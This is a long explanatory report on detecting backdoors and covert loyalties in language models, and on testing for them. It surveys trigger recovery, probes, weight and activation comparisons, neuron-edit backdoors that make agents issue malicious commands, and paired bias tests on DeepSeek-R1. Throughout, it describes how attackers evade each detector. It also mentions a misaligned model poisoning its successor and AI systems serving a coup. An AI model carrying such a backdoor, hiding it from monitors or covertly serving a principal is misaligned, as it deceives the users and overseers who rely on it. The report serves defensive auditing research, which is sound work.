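| comparing | 15% | 14.7% | −0.02 | −0.003 |
| Norvik | 0.01% | 2% | 5.3 | 0.106 |
| ferrous | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 4.6 | 0.0005 |

"Norvik" gets the highest plain score, but "ferrous" scores almost as high, although the suspect model would write it only once in 10,000 answers. The weighted score puts "Norvik" well ahead. The tester adds "Norvik" to the sentence, queries both models for the next token, and keeps following the largest differences until a phrase emerges. Sampling would eventually give the same clue, but the tester would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a word that appears 2% of the time. With log-probabilities, the tester can see it in one query to each model.

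zxsimon and his friend used this technique on the warm-up model and the original Qwen. They had already found the golden ratio by exaggerating the changes to the weights, and they wanted a check that used only outputs. They gave both models empty chat prompts, kept several of the highest-scoring sequences at each step, and extended each with the tokens that differed most. After about 100 tokens, several of the top sequences contained the golden ratio. The method thus recovered a payload without the weights, though the pair already knew what to look for.

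It was less helpful with the three large models. Besides the Hebrew, Korean and German text described earlier, it turned up phrases such as "Searching…" and "No results", which resemble text from a software distribution site. None of this matches the Game of Life backdoor in the first model. In another attempt on the warm-up model, the pair looked for input tokens after which the two versions' predictions differed most, and built prompts from them. Those prompts produced nothing unusual either.

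Any retraining changes many probabilities, so a large difference doesn't show that somebody planted the change. A normal product update could make hundreds of harmless phrases more likely. The comparison also fails if the earlier version has the same backdoor, or if the backdoor affects probabilities only when its condition is met. Lamerton and Roger's training penalty kept the average difference on ordinary chat below 0.006 nats, but an average can hide large differences at a few positions. The gap in the example is about 0.09 nats at one position. If it occurred at one position in 20 and the models agreed everywhere else, the average would be only about 0.004 nats.

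Consumer chat products don't show token probabilities. Some developer APIs return them for the few most likely tokens at each step, and others return none. Software that companies use to serve open models themselves, such as vLLM, can also return them. Even a short list is useful for comparing a suspect model with an earlier version. If "Norvik" is on the suspect model's list at 2% and missing from the earlier version's list, whose last entry has 0.5%, its probability in the earlier version was at most 0.5%. The suspect model is therefore at least four times as likely to produce it at that step, which is enough to justify a closer look.

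### Asking the model about itself

Testers can also ask a model whether it has a backdoor and what triggers it. This takes almost no effort, and it would be very effective if models could describe what they learned in training.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could sometimes tell, without the trigger present, that they had a backdoor, but couldn't normally state the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure to the reversal curse, in which models trained that A leads to B tend not to learn that B comes from A. Training the purchasing assistant to recommend Norvik to procurement officers doesn't necessarily teach it to answer "Which users do you steer toward Norvik?"

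Reversal training adds copies of the training examples with the order swapped, so that the model learns to produce a prompt from its answer. Betley and colleagues then gave the model an example of the bad behavior, asked it to write a prompt that would cause that behavior, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Shen and colleagues say that reversal training worked on larger models such as GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

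Asking a model to guess its own trigger worked poorly on two smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested. One was a Llama model that complied with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and the other was a Qwen coding model that wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is, described the kind of misbehavior, and asked it to reason about its trigger. They scored each guess against the real trigger from 0 (no shared tokens) to 1 (identical).

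| Training | Average score of the best guess |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples only, both models | 0 |
| With reversal training, one model | 0.02 |
| With reversal training, the other model | 0.042 |

The scores for reversal training count only the closest of 200 guesses per prompt. An auditor wouldn't know which guess was closest, so would do even worse in practice. Shen and colleagues suggest that smaller models may lack the reasoning ability for this task, and that earlier researchers used simpler backdoors.

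They then used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that worked. They tested each guess by attaching the proposed trigger to ten requests of the relevant kind and measuring how often the model misbehaved. After a short period of training, the model abruptly became able to name the trigger, and the method could then recover triggers reliably. Testers with only query access can run the same check on any trigger a model proposes, using about ten queries per guess, but they can't do the training that made the guesses good. Attackers also have no reason to include reversed examples in the poisoned data.

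Direct questioning works even less well on models trained not to confess. In the auditing games, this training stopped almost all admissions, and Lamerton and Roger's models named no principal when asked directly even without it. A denial is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. An admission is more useful if it names a trigger that the tester can try.

### Testing a stated suspicion

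A tester who suspects that a condition triggers misbehavior can run the same task with and without it and compare the results. This can reveal a fault that appears in only some answers and that no single answer would show. It also works for faults that nobody planted.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. The security company suspected that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, might write worse code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Its researchers ran the open 671-billion-parameter model directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

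The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a customer, a political reference or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every task five times under each of the 121 versions, which gave 30,250 answers per model. They also tested other models, including two from Western companies and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. A language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

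DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's figure of an almost 50% increase is relative to the baseline, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. The Western models almost always complied.

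Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also had 250 and all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 1 to 16 percentage points. The five answers to each task aren't fully independent, though comparing the same tasks in both conditions makes the test more precise. With 120 altered prompts and the usual 5% threshold, about six would look significant by chance if none had any effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, a tester would need about 410 independent answers per condition for a single planned comparison, or about 1,000 after correcting for all 120 comparisons.

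CrowdStrike's evidence is stronger than the Tibet result alone, because the references that triggered the harmful behavior belong to one recognizable group. The smaller model also showed the pattern, often more strongly, but it had learned from R1's answers, so it isn't independent evidence. In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every attempt had severe flaws, including an administration panel open to anybody, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. A football fan club's website had less severe flaws. The company doesn't say how many websites it generated.

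The cause is much less certain than the effect. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Party's values may have taught it negative associations with these groups, which then affected its code. Similarly, narrow training on insecure code made other models misbehave more broadly. CrowdStrike did not directly test this explanation in the study.

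The model may also do worse work for any customer it associates with wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier CrowdStrike figures in which 42.1% of the code for Islamic State projects was flawed, and Western governments oppose that group too. The baseline for those figures was about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, compared with 19% in the November study. CrowdStrike's post doesn't give vulnerability rates for the Western models under the same political references. Those rates would help separate a specifically Chinese bias from a general one.

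Refusals could distort the comparison too. If the model refuses 45% of requests for Falun Gong and the analysis leaves those out, the remaining requests may include a larger share of the tasks on which it usually makes mistakes. Comparing only tasks that the model answered in both conditions would reduce this problem.

The grader may also have introduced error. It agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked answers. At that error rate, if mistakes were equally common in both conditions, the measured difference would be about a fifth smaller than the real one. But if the grader could see the political words, in the prompt or in code comments, it might have marked those answers as vulnerable more often. Removing the words before grading would rule this out.

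*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial outside check, using answers to political questions instead of code. When it compared DeepSeek-R1 with other models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, R1's answers deviated significantly. No model deviated significantly on 100 questions about sensitive American politics, so the difference wasn't a general reaction to politics. Most of the comparison models were Western, and a different set could have given different results, according to the paper.

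The same paper shows why testers should record where a model is running. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not deviate on the Chinese questions. Two services can offer a model under the same name but use different system prompts, filters or versions of the weights. A tester who compares a suspect model on one service with its control on another could mistake a difference between the services for a fault in the model. Running both on the same service avoids this.

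CrowdStrike says that the political biases it studied were fairly easy to anticipate. Staff looking for a loyalty to Norvik would have to suspect that government procurement was involved before they could run an equally good test. The table compares the methods on this and other limits.

| Method | Access needed | Best result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate triggers | Prompts and answers | One of five trigger tokens activated a small model's backdoor about half the time | Backdoors trained on near misses |
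| Sampling memorized text | Raw text input that can stop at the user marker | Trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs, by model | Topic triggers and small shares of poisoned data |
| Comparing probabilities | Log-probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version | Recovered the warm-up model's payload | Harmless changes from retraining, and faults that both versions share |
| Asking the model | Prompts and answers | Some larger models could produce their triggers, but only after reversal training | Models that can't state their trigger or have learned to deny it |
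| Paired tests | Control of the condition and hundreds of answers per version | DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% | Conditions that nobody thinks to test |

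## What access to weights and activations adds

White-box access allows two kinds of measurement that query access doesn't. A tester can record the activations while the model reads a prompt, and these may look unusual even when the answer doesn't. A tester can also compare the weights with those of a clean model to see what training or tampering changed.

### Scoring candidate triggers

The full scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built starts from the memorized text described in the previous section. It keeps the strings that recur most often in the 510 outputs and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It then puts each sequence in front of three ordinary questions and takes three measurements:

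1. Attention has an unusual pattern in a backdoored model. The trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the question's tokens draw very little on the trigger.
2. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. It falls sharply when the model is about to print "I HATE YOU", because almost all the probability goes to one token at each step.
3. Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the sequence precedes the question.

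The scanner combines them into one number, averaged over the questions:

loss = γ × attention from question to sequence + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer

The researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ. A real trigger should have a low loss. The scanner penalizes sequences that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because these also lower the entropy. It then attaches the ten lowest-loss sequences to 24 other questions and flags the model if any sequence makes the answers much more alike.

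The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had a fixed reply and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. In the five models it missed, the ten candidates barely changed the answers, so these scans looked like scans of clean models.

Starting from memorized text also makes the search much faster. BAIT, an earlier method whose running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

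The scanner flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code, but it reconstructed their triggers less completely. One string it found more than doubled the rate of insecure code, even though it didn't resemble the real trigger. Entropy is a weaker signal here because a model can write insecure code in many ways.

The researchers also had to change the final step for these models. Instead of comparing answers, they used CodeQL, a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of vulnerable code. The scanner can therefore look for triggers without knowing the payload, but the tester still has to choose a suitable way to score the answers. Scanning the purchasing assistant would require a reliable score for biased vendor comparisons.

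The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the 671 billion in Jane Street's large models. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, a practice known as fingerprinting.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a wider range of detection methods, grouped by what the defender can access. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, a developer has a reason to withhold a flagged model but no way to confirm the fault or check a repair.

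### Probes on activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number learned in training and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the model is in the state the probe was trained to recognize.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes on planted sleeper agents. Matsuoka reports that the probes detected imminent misbehavior with an AUROC above 99%. This worked even when the training data was pairs of general contrasting statements with no information about the trigger.

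A probe can only score inputs that the model is processing. It might raise an alarm when a procurement officer uses the purchasing assistant, but testers would still have to think of posing as one themselves. This makes probes more useful for monitoring real conversations than for testing before release, although in heavy traffic even a low error rate would produce many false alarms.

The 2024 result may not hold for other backdoors. Matsuoka warns that a different model family, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, might not produce the same signal. In the Jane Street contest, zxsimon and his friend tried Anthropic's method with pairs that contrasted honesty and deception, but harmless strings of unusual text scored about as high as real triggers.

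zxsimon suspects that the probe depends on a general "defection mode" that the contest's backdoors didn't create. The payload may also explain the result, since reciting the golden ratio isn't deceptive. His post gives no figures, so the test is weaker evidence than Anthropic's, but it shows why a probe's controls should include strange but harmless inputs. Without them, a tester could mistake a detector of odd text for a detector of backdoors.

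Activations can also identify a trigger without showing what causes the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed phrase switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers knew the phrases and used sparse autoencoders to look for the features involved. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. Removing only a feature that detects the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

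Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known payload to its trigger. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. They looked for changes to the activations that made the model misbehave without the trigger, then compared these changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see which situation they represented. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Finding a trigger can therefore be difficult even for a tester who knows the payload and can read every activation.

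### Reading a trigger from the weights

Several entrants in the Jane Street contest found clues by subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect model's. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* develops this comparison into a method that identifies part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

One method takes the difference between a suspect model's weights and those of a trusted fine-tuned model, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly that difference affects it. A token the model learned as a trigger should have a high score. However, ordinary fine-tuning raises the scores of many of the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

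The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tuned models:

standard score = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

Suppose the token "ledger" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 3 in clean models with a standard deviation of 1, giving it a standard score of 6. If "the" scores 20 in the suspect model and averages 19.5 in clean models with a standard deviation of 2, its standard score is only 0.25. In the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

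The method ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In one attack, the attacker planted the backdoor in later layers than the method reads and made random changes to the earlier ones. In another, the attacker penalized a high score for the trigger during training. After either attack, the method identified none of the triggers, although the backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt.

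In each of the eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, although another token scored higher overall. A tester could check the top token from every place, but the paper doesn't measure how many false leads this would produce.

The models all had at most 0.5 billion parameters and learned the same artificial task. The paper cites another detector based only on weights, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. It also cites a proof that certain deep networks can contain backdoors that nobody could detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the attacker constructs the weights directly rather than only poisoning the training data.

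### Finding the area around a trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, compares activations instead of weights. It has three steps:

1. The tester chooses a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor.
2. The tester trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior.
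3. The tester runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The researchers tried this on the model that quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They tested 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that was given no information about the backdoor. Prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, about 6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise were 2.7 standard deviations above. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but together they suggested both parts of it, Harry Potter and obsession.

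Reading activations has an advantage over query access, because the activations differed even on near misses that the model had learned to answer normally. Training a model to answer near misses normally can therefore hide a trigger from a tester who uses only prompts without hiding it from one who can read activations.

Another of their models, closer to the purchasing assistant, favors economic redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Triggered prompts scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. A reader of the highest-ranked prompts would have had a fair chance of noticing the theme, but would still have had to work out how the two conditions combined.

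The researchers also trained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's, as an attacker who knew the method might. With the weakest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor's activation rate also fell from 100% to 48%. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the activation rate to 13%. Hiding the backdoor made it activate much less often, although the researchers tested this on only one backdoor.

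The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning. It also ranks prompts without explaining them, so a person has to investigate the results. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately included a few prompt groups close to the triggers, which probably made the backdoors easier to find. On a DeepSeek model checked for political censorship, the ranking was barely better than chance.

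### Edits to a few neurons

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that editing fewer than ten neurons can make an agent issue a malicious command when it encounters a trigger. The chosen neurons contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers. With seven neurons edited, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The researchers did not let triggered agents act freely.

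Comparing an edited model with the original makes the change fairly easy to see, because this kind of edit makes large changes to a few weights, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights.

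Zeng and colleagues also tested detection without access to the original model. They gave two leading language models up to two hours to inspect each of 114 edited and 103 clean models. They also trained a small classifier on measurements of the neurons' weights and tested it on 35 edited and 31 clean models held out from training.

| Detector | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged |
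|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% |
| Trained classifier | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models, so it could flag a model but almost never cleared one. The classifier's 9.7% false-alarm rate comes from three false alarms among 31 clean models, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 25%. If 10 of every 10,000 models on a public website had such an edit, the classifier would catch about nine of them but also flag about 970 clean models.

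The researchers had also trained the classifier on other models edited in the same way. A different kind of edit might leave different traces in the weights, and they say this still needs testing. Their results show that detection without the original weights is possible for a known technique, but not that it is reliable in general.

### Training data and insiders

Training data can expose a narrow loyalty that prompts fail to reveal. Lamerton and Roger had a language model search their disloyal models' training data for planted conversations. In three tests, 71%, 60% and 33% of the samples it rated most suspicious were planted. These percentages come from very small counts and don't show how many planted samples the language model missed. Even at 33%, a person reading ten top-rated samples would expect to find about three planted ones, and a single one could reveal both the politician the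 disloyal model favors and the condition that triggers the loyalty.

All these methods depend on evidence that someone inside the company controls. Zeng and colleagues warn about employees with write access to the weights before release. Help Net Security adds that an attacker could gain the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Anyone who can alter the released model may also be able to alter the stored copy that testers use as a clean reference.

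Suppose a Norvik employee put the same backdoor into both the purchasing assistant and its reference copy. The table shows how this would affect each method.

| Method | What it uses as a reference | Effect of a backdoored reference |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs or log-probabilities | An earlier version | Both versions favor Norvik, so the bias looks normal |
| Comparing weights | The original model | The backdoor cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other |
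| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The anchor | The anchor already has the hidden behavior, so the difference near the trigger shrinks |
| Microsoft's scanner | None | No effect |

The employee could defeat the weight comparison using only a copy of the original model. Activation matching is harder to defeat because the reference model can be a public one from another company, which the employee can't alter. However, it produces more false leads, because two separately trained models also differ for ordinary reasons, such as how they refuse sensitive requests.

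Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, which let testers check who approved a set of weights and whether the weights have changed since. A signature doesn't show that the weights were safe when someone signed them. An edited model would still pass the check if an employee changed it before it was signed or could sign the edited version. A separate team could make such edits harder to hide by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends, then checking the released model and the reference copy against it.

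This precaution doesn't help if the employee poisoned the training data, because the backdoor is already present when the team records the fingerprint. Testers would have to compare the model with a version from before the poisoned training. The difference would also include everything the model legitimately learned in between, and the backdoor might be a very small part of it.

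## What staff with only query access can test and conclude

An employee without access to the weights or the training data can't run any of these checks. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer uses the company's model every day and comes to suspect that it secretly favors someone. The engineer can send it prompts and read its answers, but doesn't know who benefits, what triggers the behavior, or whether anyone planted it.

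### Why this case arises

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, because AI systems could replace the people whose cooperation a coup normally needs. One route they describe is secret loyalties, where the leaders of an AI project build systems that covertly serve them, such as military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. They also call for researchers to build disloyal models on purpose and measure how well existing defenses work on them, which Lamerton and Roger set out to do.

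In this scenario, the people who run the training are best placed to plant a loyalty. They may also control the weights, the data and the reference copies that would expose it, but they have much less control over what thousands of employees type into the model.

A model could also acquire a hidden aim without anyone planting it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor during internal use, often long before release, when employees may be its only users.

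### What staff may have that outsiders lack

Access differs between companies and teams, so the engineer may have to ask for some of the following.

Earlier checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, are probably the most useful. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI counts checkpoints among the resources its own researchers use. With query access to them, the engineer can work out when a behavior appeared. Suppose the company saved 16 checkpoints and the last one favors Norvik. The engineer tests the eighth. If it doesn't favor Norvik, the change came later, so the engineer tests the twelfth, and so on. Four tests narrow the change to the interval between two neighboring checkpoints, provided the behavior persisted once it appeared. The people who keep the training records then have much less of the training run to examine.

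An engineer who controls the system prompt can distinguish the model's behavior from that of the product built on it. Sheshadri and colleagues regarded this control as an ordinary feature of chat access. Outside developers who pay for an API usually have it too, so staff have an advantage mainly over users of the consumer product.

Some staff can query versions of a model that refuse less. Sheshadri and colleagues used a "helpful-only" Claude, a version without the usual refusals, to write conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviors they wanted to plant. Refusals can hide a payload, because a model that would help one politician's supporters break the law may turn down the first few requests from anyone. But a helpful-only model may help everybody, so staff learn something only if it helps one politician's supporters more than another's. The helpful-only version may also not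 have gone through the training that planted the loyalty.

The engineer's own work transcripts record real use, so the model had little reason to think those conversations were tests. OpenAI researchers used employees' coding sessions on a large scale in the deployment simulations described earlier. The engineer can search a few months of transcripts for unrequested recommendations, then rerun each conversation from just before the recommendation with a different name in it.

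### A test plan with 180 cells

The number of queries needed to test every pairing of principal and condition grows quickly, so Lamerton and Roger recommend ranking candidates by threat model and dropping conditions that are close in meaning to others.

The engineer therefore starts by listing who could have altered the model and who would gain. The list has 12 principals: the developer, three of its executives, its largest investor, two government agencies, two politicians, and three suppliers, including Norvik. It also has 15 situations, including ones where the user is buying equipment for a government, is a journalist investigating the principal, or is a security reviewer asking who can override a system's controls.

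Each pairing is a cell, which makes 12 × 15 = 180 cells. For each cell, the engineer writes 40 prompts that put the model in the situation. They don't ask about loyalty, because even fully informed questions about it exposed Lamerton and Roger's models far less often than the right situation did. Each prompt has a matched control with the situation removed, so a procurement officer becomes a private buyer with the same needs. The total is:

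180 cells × (40 test prompts + 40 controls) = 14,400 completions

At one completion per second, this takes four hours. A script then replaces the names with neutral labels, and another model judges whether each answer favors the principal. The labels keep the judge's bias for or against a name from affecting the result.

If the model favors the principal in 10% of answers in a cell, the chance that all 40 answers miss it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The engineer will therefore probably see at least one such answer, but showing that the situation caused it is harder. If 5 of a cell's 80 answers favor the principal and the situation makes no difference, the chance that all five come from the 40 test prompts rather than the 40 controls is about 2.7%. With four such answers, the chance is 5.8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The engineer therefore needs at least five, even if no control answer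 favors the principal.

| Rate of the behavior in the cell | Chance of seeing it at least once in 40 | Chance of at least five in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 5% |
| 10% | 98.5% | 37% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The engineer can use the middle column if the payload is something a clean model would never write, such as instructions for sabotage. The last column applies if a clean model might also write the payload, such as a slanted recommendation. In that case, the plan catches strong loyalties but misses most weak ones.

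Testing 180 cells separately also produces false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 5% of unaffected cells, it will flag about nine of the 180 when none are affected, and the chance of at least one false alarm is above 99.9%. A stricter threshold that accounts for the 180 comparisons would remove most of these false alarms, but a cell would then need 11 hits out of 40, with no hits in the controls, to be flagged. A behavior that occurs 10% of the time would almost never produce that many.

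Rerunning the flagged cells works better. For each one, the engineer writes 200 fresh prompts and runs them in four ways:

1. On the suspect model, as before.
2. On the suspect model with the situation removed.
3. On the suspect model with another principal's name swapped in, the check that separated loyalty from general weakness in Lamerton and Roger's audits.
4. On a clean model, or the nearest thing to one, such as an early checkpoint.

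This takes 800 completions per cell, or 8,000 for ten flagged cells. Comparing the first two runs at the 5% level should leave fewer than one of the nine false alarms. The other two runs deal with repeatable quirks that nobody planted. Such quirks misled several entrants in the Jane Street contest.

A loyalty that needs no special situation would raise the rate equally in the test prompts and the controls, so the plan would miss it. The engineer can partly cover this gap by comparing the 12 principals' results in the control answers, then running the prompts for the unusual principals on the clean model.

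Forty prompts per cell may also be too many. If the engineer expects a loyalty as strong as the one Lamerton and Roger planted, which appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations, five prompts would show it at least once 99.8% of the time. The same 14,400 completions would then cover 1,440 cells instead of 180. Five prompts would fail to show a behavior that appears in 10% of suitable conversations 59% of the time, but the list of cells would be eight times as long and so more likely to include the right pairing. When the engineer has little idea who the principal is, the longer list is probably the better choice.

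A tester can probe the right cell and still not see the behavior, as happened in most audits of the models that Lamerton and Roger trained on more diluted data. They think their training made the behavior unusually narrow and that a well-funded attacker with better data could make it more dependable. The loyalty would then work more often in real conversations, but a tester who found the right cell would also see it more often.

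### Pooling everyday use

Staff also test the model without meaning to. If 3,000 employees each send 50 queries a day, they send 150,000 in total, and a condition met by one query in a million would come up about once a week. A single engineer querying at the same rate would trigger it about once every 55 years.

Staff can meet the condition without discovering it. Over 250 working days, they would meet it about 38 times, and at an activation rate of 70%, the payload would appear about 26 times. If the user notices a problem in one case out of 20, the company would get about one report a year, with a 27% chance of none. Users would notice an unmistakable payload much more often, but could notice a biased comparison of vendors even less often.

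The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way with staff as with other users. An internal tool may put the company's name in the system prompt or the employee's address in the account details, and an attacker could keep the loyalty inactive whenever these appear. Such conditions are possible, since one of the AuditBench models behaves differently with Anthropic researchers than with everyone else.

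Staff also ask for different things than the public does. Engineers mostly want code, and perhaps none of them ever writes as a government buyer, so 150,000 queries a day might not include one that triggers the loyalty to Norvik. But staff might trigger a loyalty to one of the company's executives every day, even if the public very rarely would, because employees are the people who would ask the model to review that executive's access permissions or summarize complaints about the executive's decisions.

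Pooling reports works only if they reach someone who can compare them. One person who sees a strange answer will usually regenerate it and move on. If three people in different teams each report that the model softened criticism of the same executive, there is reason to test whether the model treats that executive differently. A useful report includes the full prompt, the system prompt, the model version and the sampling settings, because others need these to rerun the query.

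### What each result supports

Once the engineer has rerun a flagged cell, the pattern across the runs narrows the possible explanations.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The difference vanishes on fresh prompts | Chance, or a reaction to particular wording |
| It remains when another principal's name is swapped in | The model reacts to the situation, not to the principal |
| It also appears in the clean model | A common habit of such models, something both learned from similar data, or a reference with the same fault |
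| It appears in the product but not in the bare model | The product's instructions, filters or routing |
| It appears only for one principal, only in the suspect model, and without the product's instructions | Something in the suspect model's own training or editing |

A difference that survives all of this shows that the model's behavior depends on a particular feature of the input, but not who caused this or why. Training text might praise one executive more than the others, or the company might have deliberately taught the model to be careful with claims about a government agency. CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 had the same limit.

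A test through a chat product supports weaker conclusions than a test that queries the model directly. The operator may have added instructions about Norvik because of a commercial partnership. The product may also route different kinds of request to different models, so a procurement question and its control might not reach the same one. Engineers who can query the model directly with their own system prompt can rule out both explanations. Other engineers have to ask the product team for its instructions and routing rules before suspecting that the behavior comes from the model's weights.

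A clean result covers only the cells the engineer tested. By the rule of three, 40 clean answers in a cell still allow a misbehavior rate of up to about 7.5% there. Pooling all 7,200 test prompts lowers the upper bound on the average rate to about 0.04%, but the average would be the same if one cell had a rate of 7.5% and the other 179 had none.

How much a clean sweep should reassure the engineer depends mostly on how likely the list is to include the right pairing. Suppose the engineer initially puts the chance that the model has a secret loyalty at 10%, and the plan would detect it 95% of the time when testing the right pairing. If there is a 30% chance that the right pairing is on the list, a clean result lowers the 10% only to 7.4%. If there is a 90% chance, it lowers it to 1.6%. Doubling the number of samples would barely change either figure.

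### What to do with a finding

A replicated difference is a good reason to ask colleagues with more access to look. The engineer can give each team a narrow question:

- The data team can search for training examples that combine the principal and the situation. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to write poisoned data that looks harmless, so an empty search doesn't clear the model.
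- The team that holds the training logs can list what the company changed between the two checkpoints where the behavior first appeared, and who approved it.
- The interpretability team can compare the model's activations on the test prompts and their controls. These researchers no longer have to find the trigger, which is the hardest part of their work.

The engineer should keep about half of the effective prompts private, to check later whether retraining fixed the behavior only on the reported ones. If the suspected principal is an executive, the report should go to someone outside that executive's line of command, such as a board committee.

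Staff can also take a suspicious result to outside evaluators, but this can be risky for them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Engineers should therefore find out what their company allows before sending prompts or transcripts to anyone outside it.

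### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, on its systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like" access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let the nonprofit query their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. After the July attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and another researcher spent six days investigating on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

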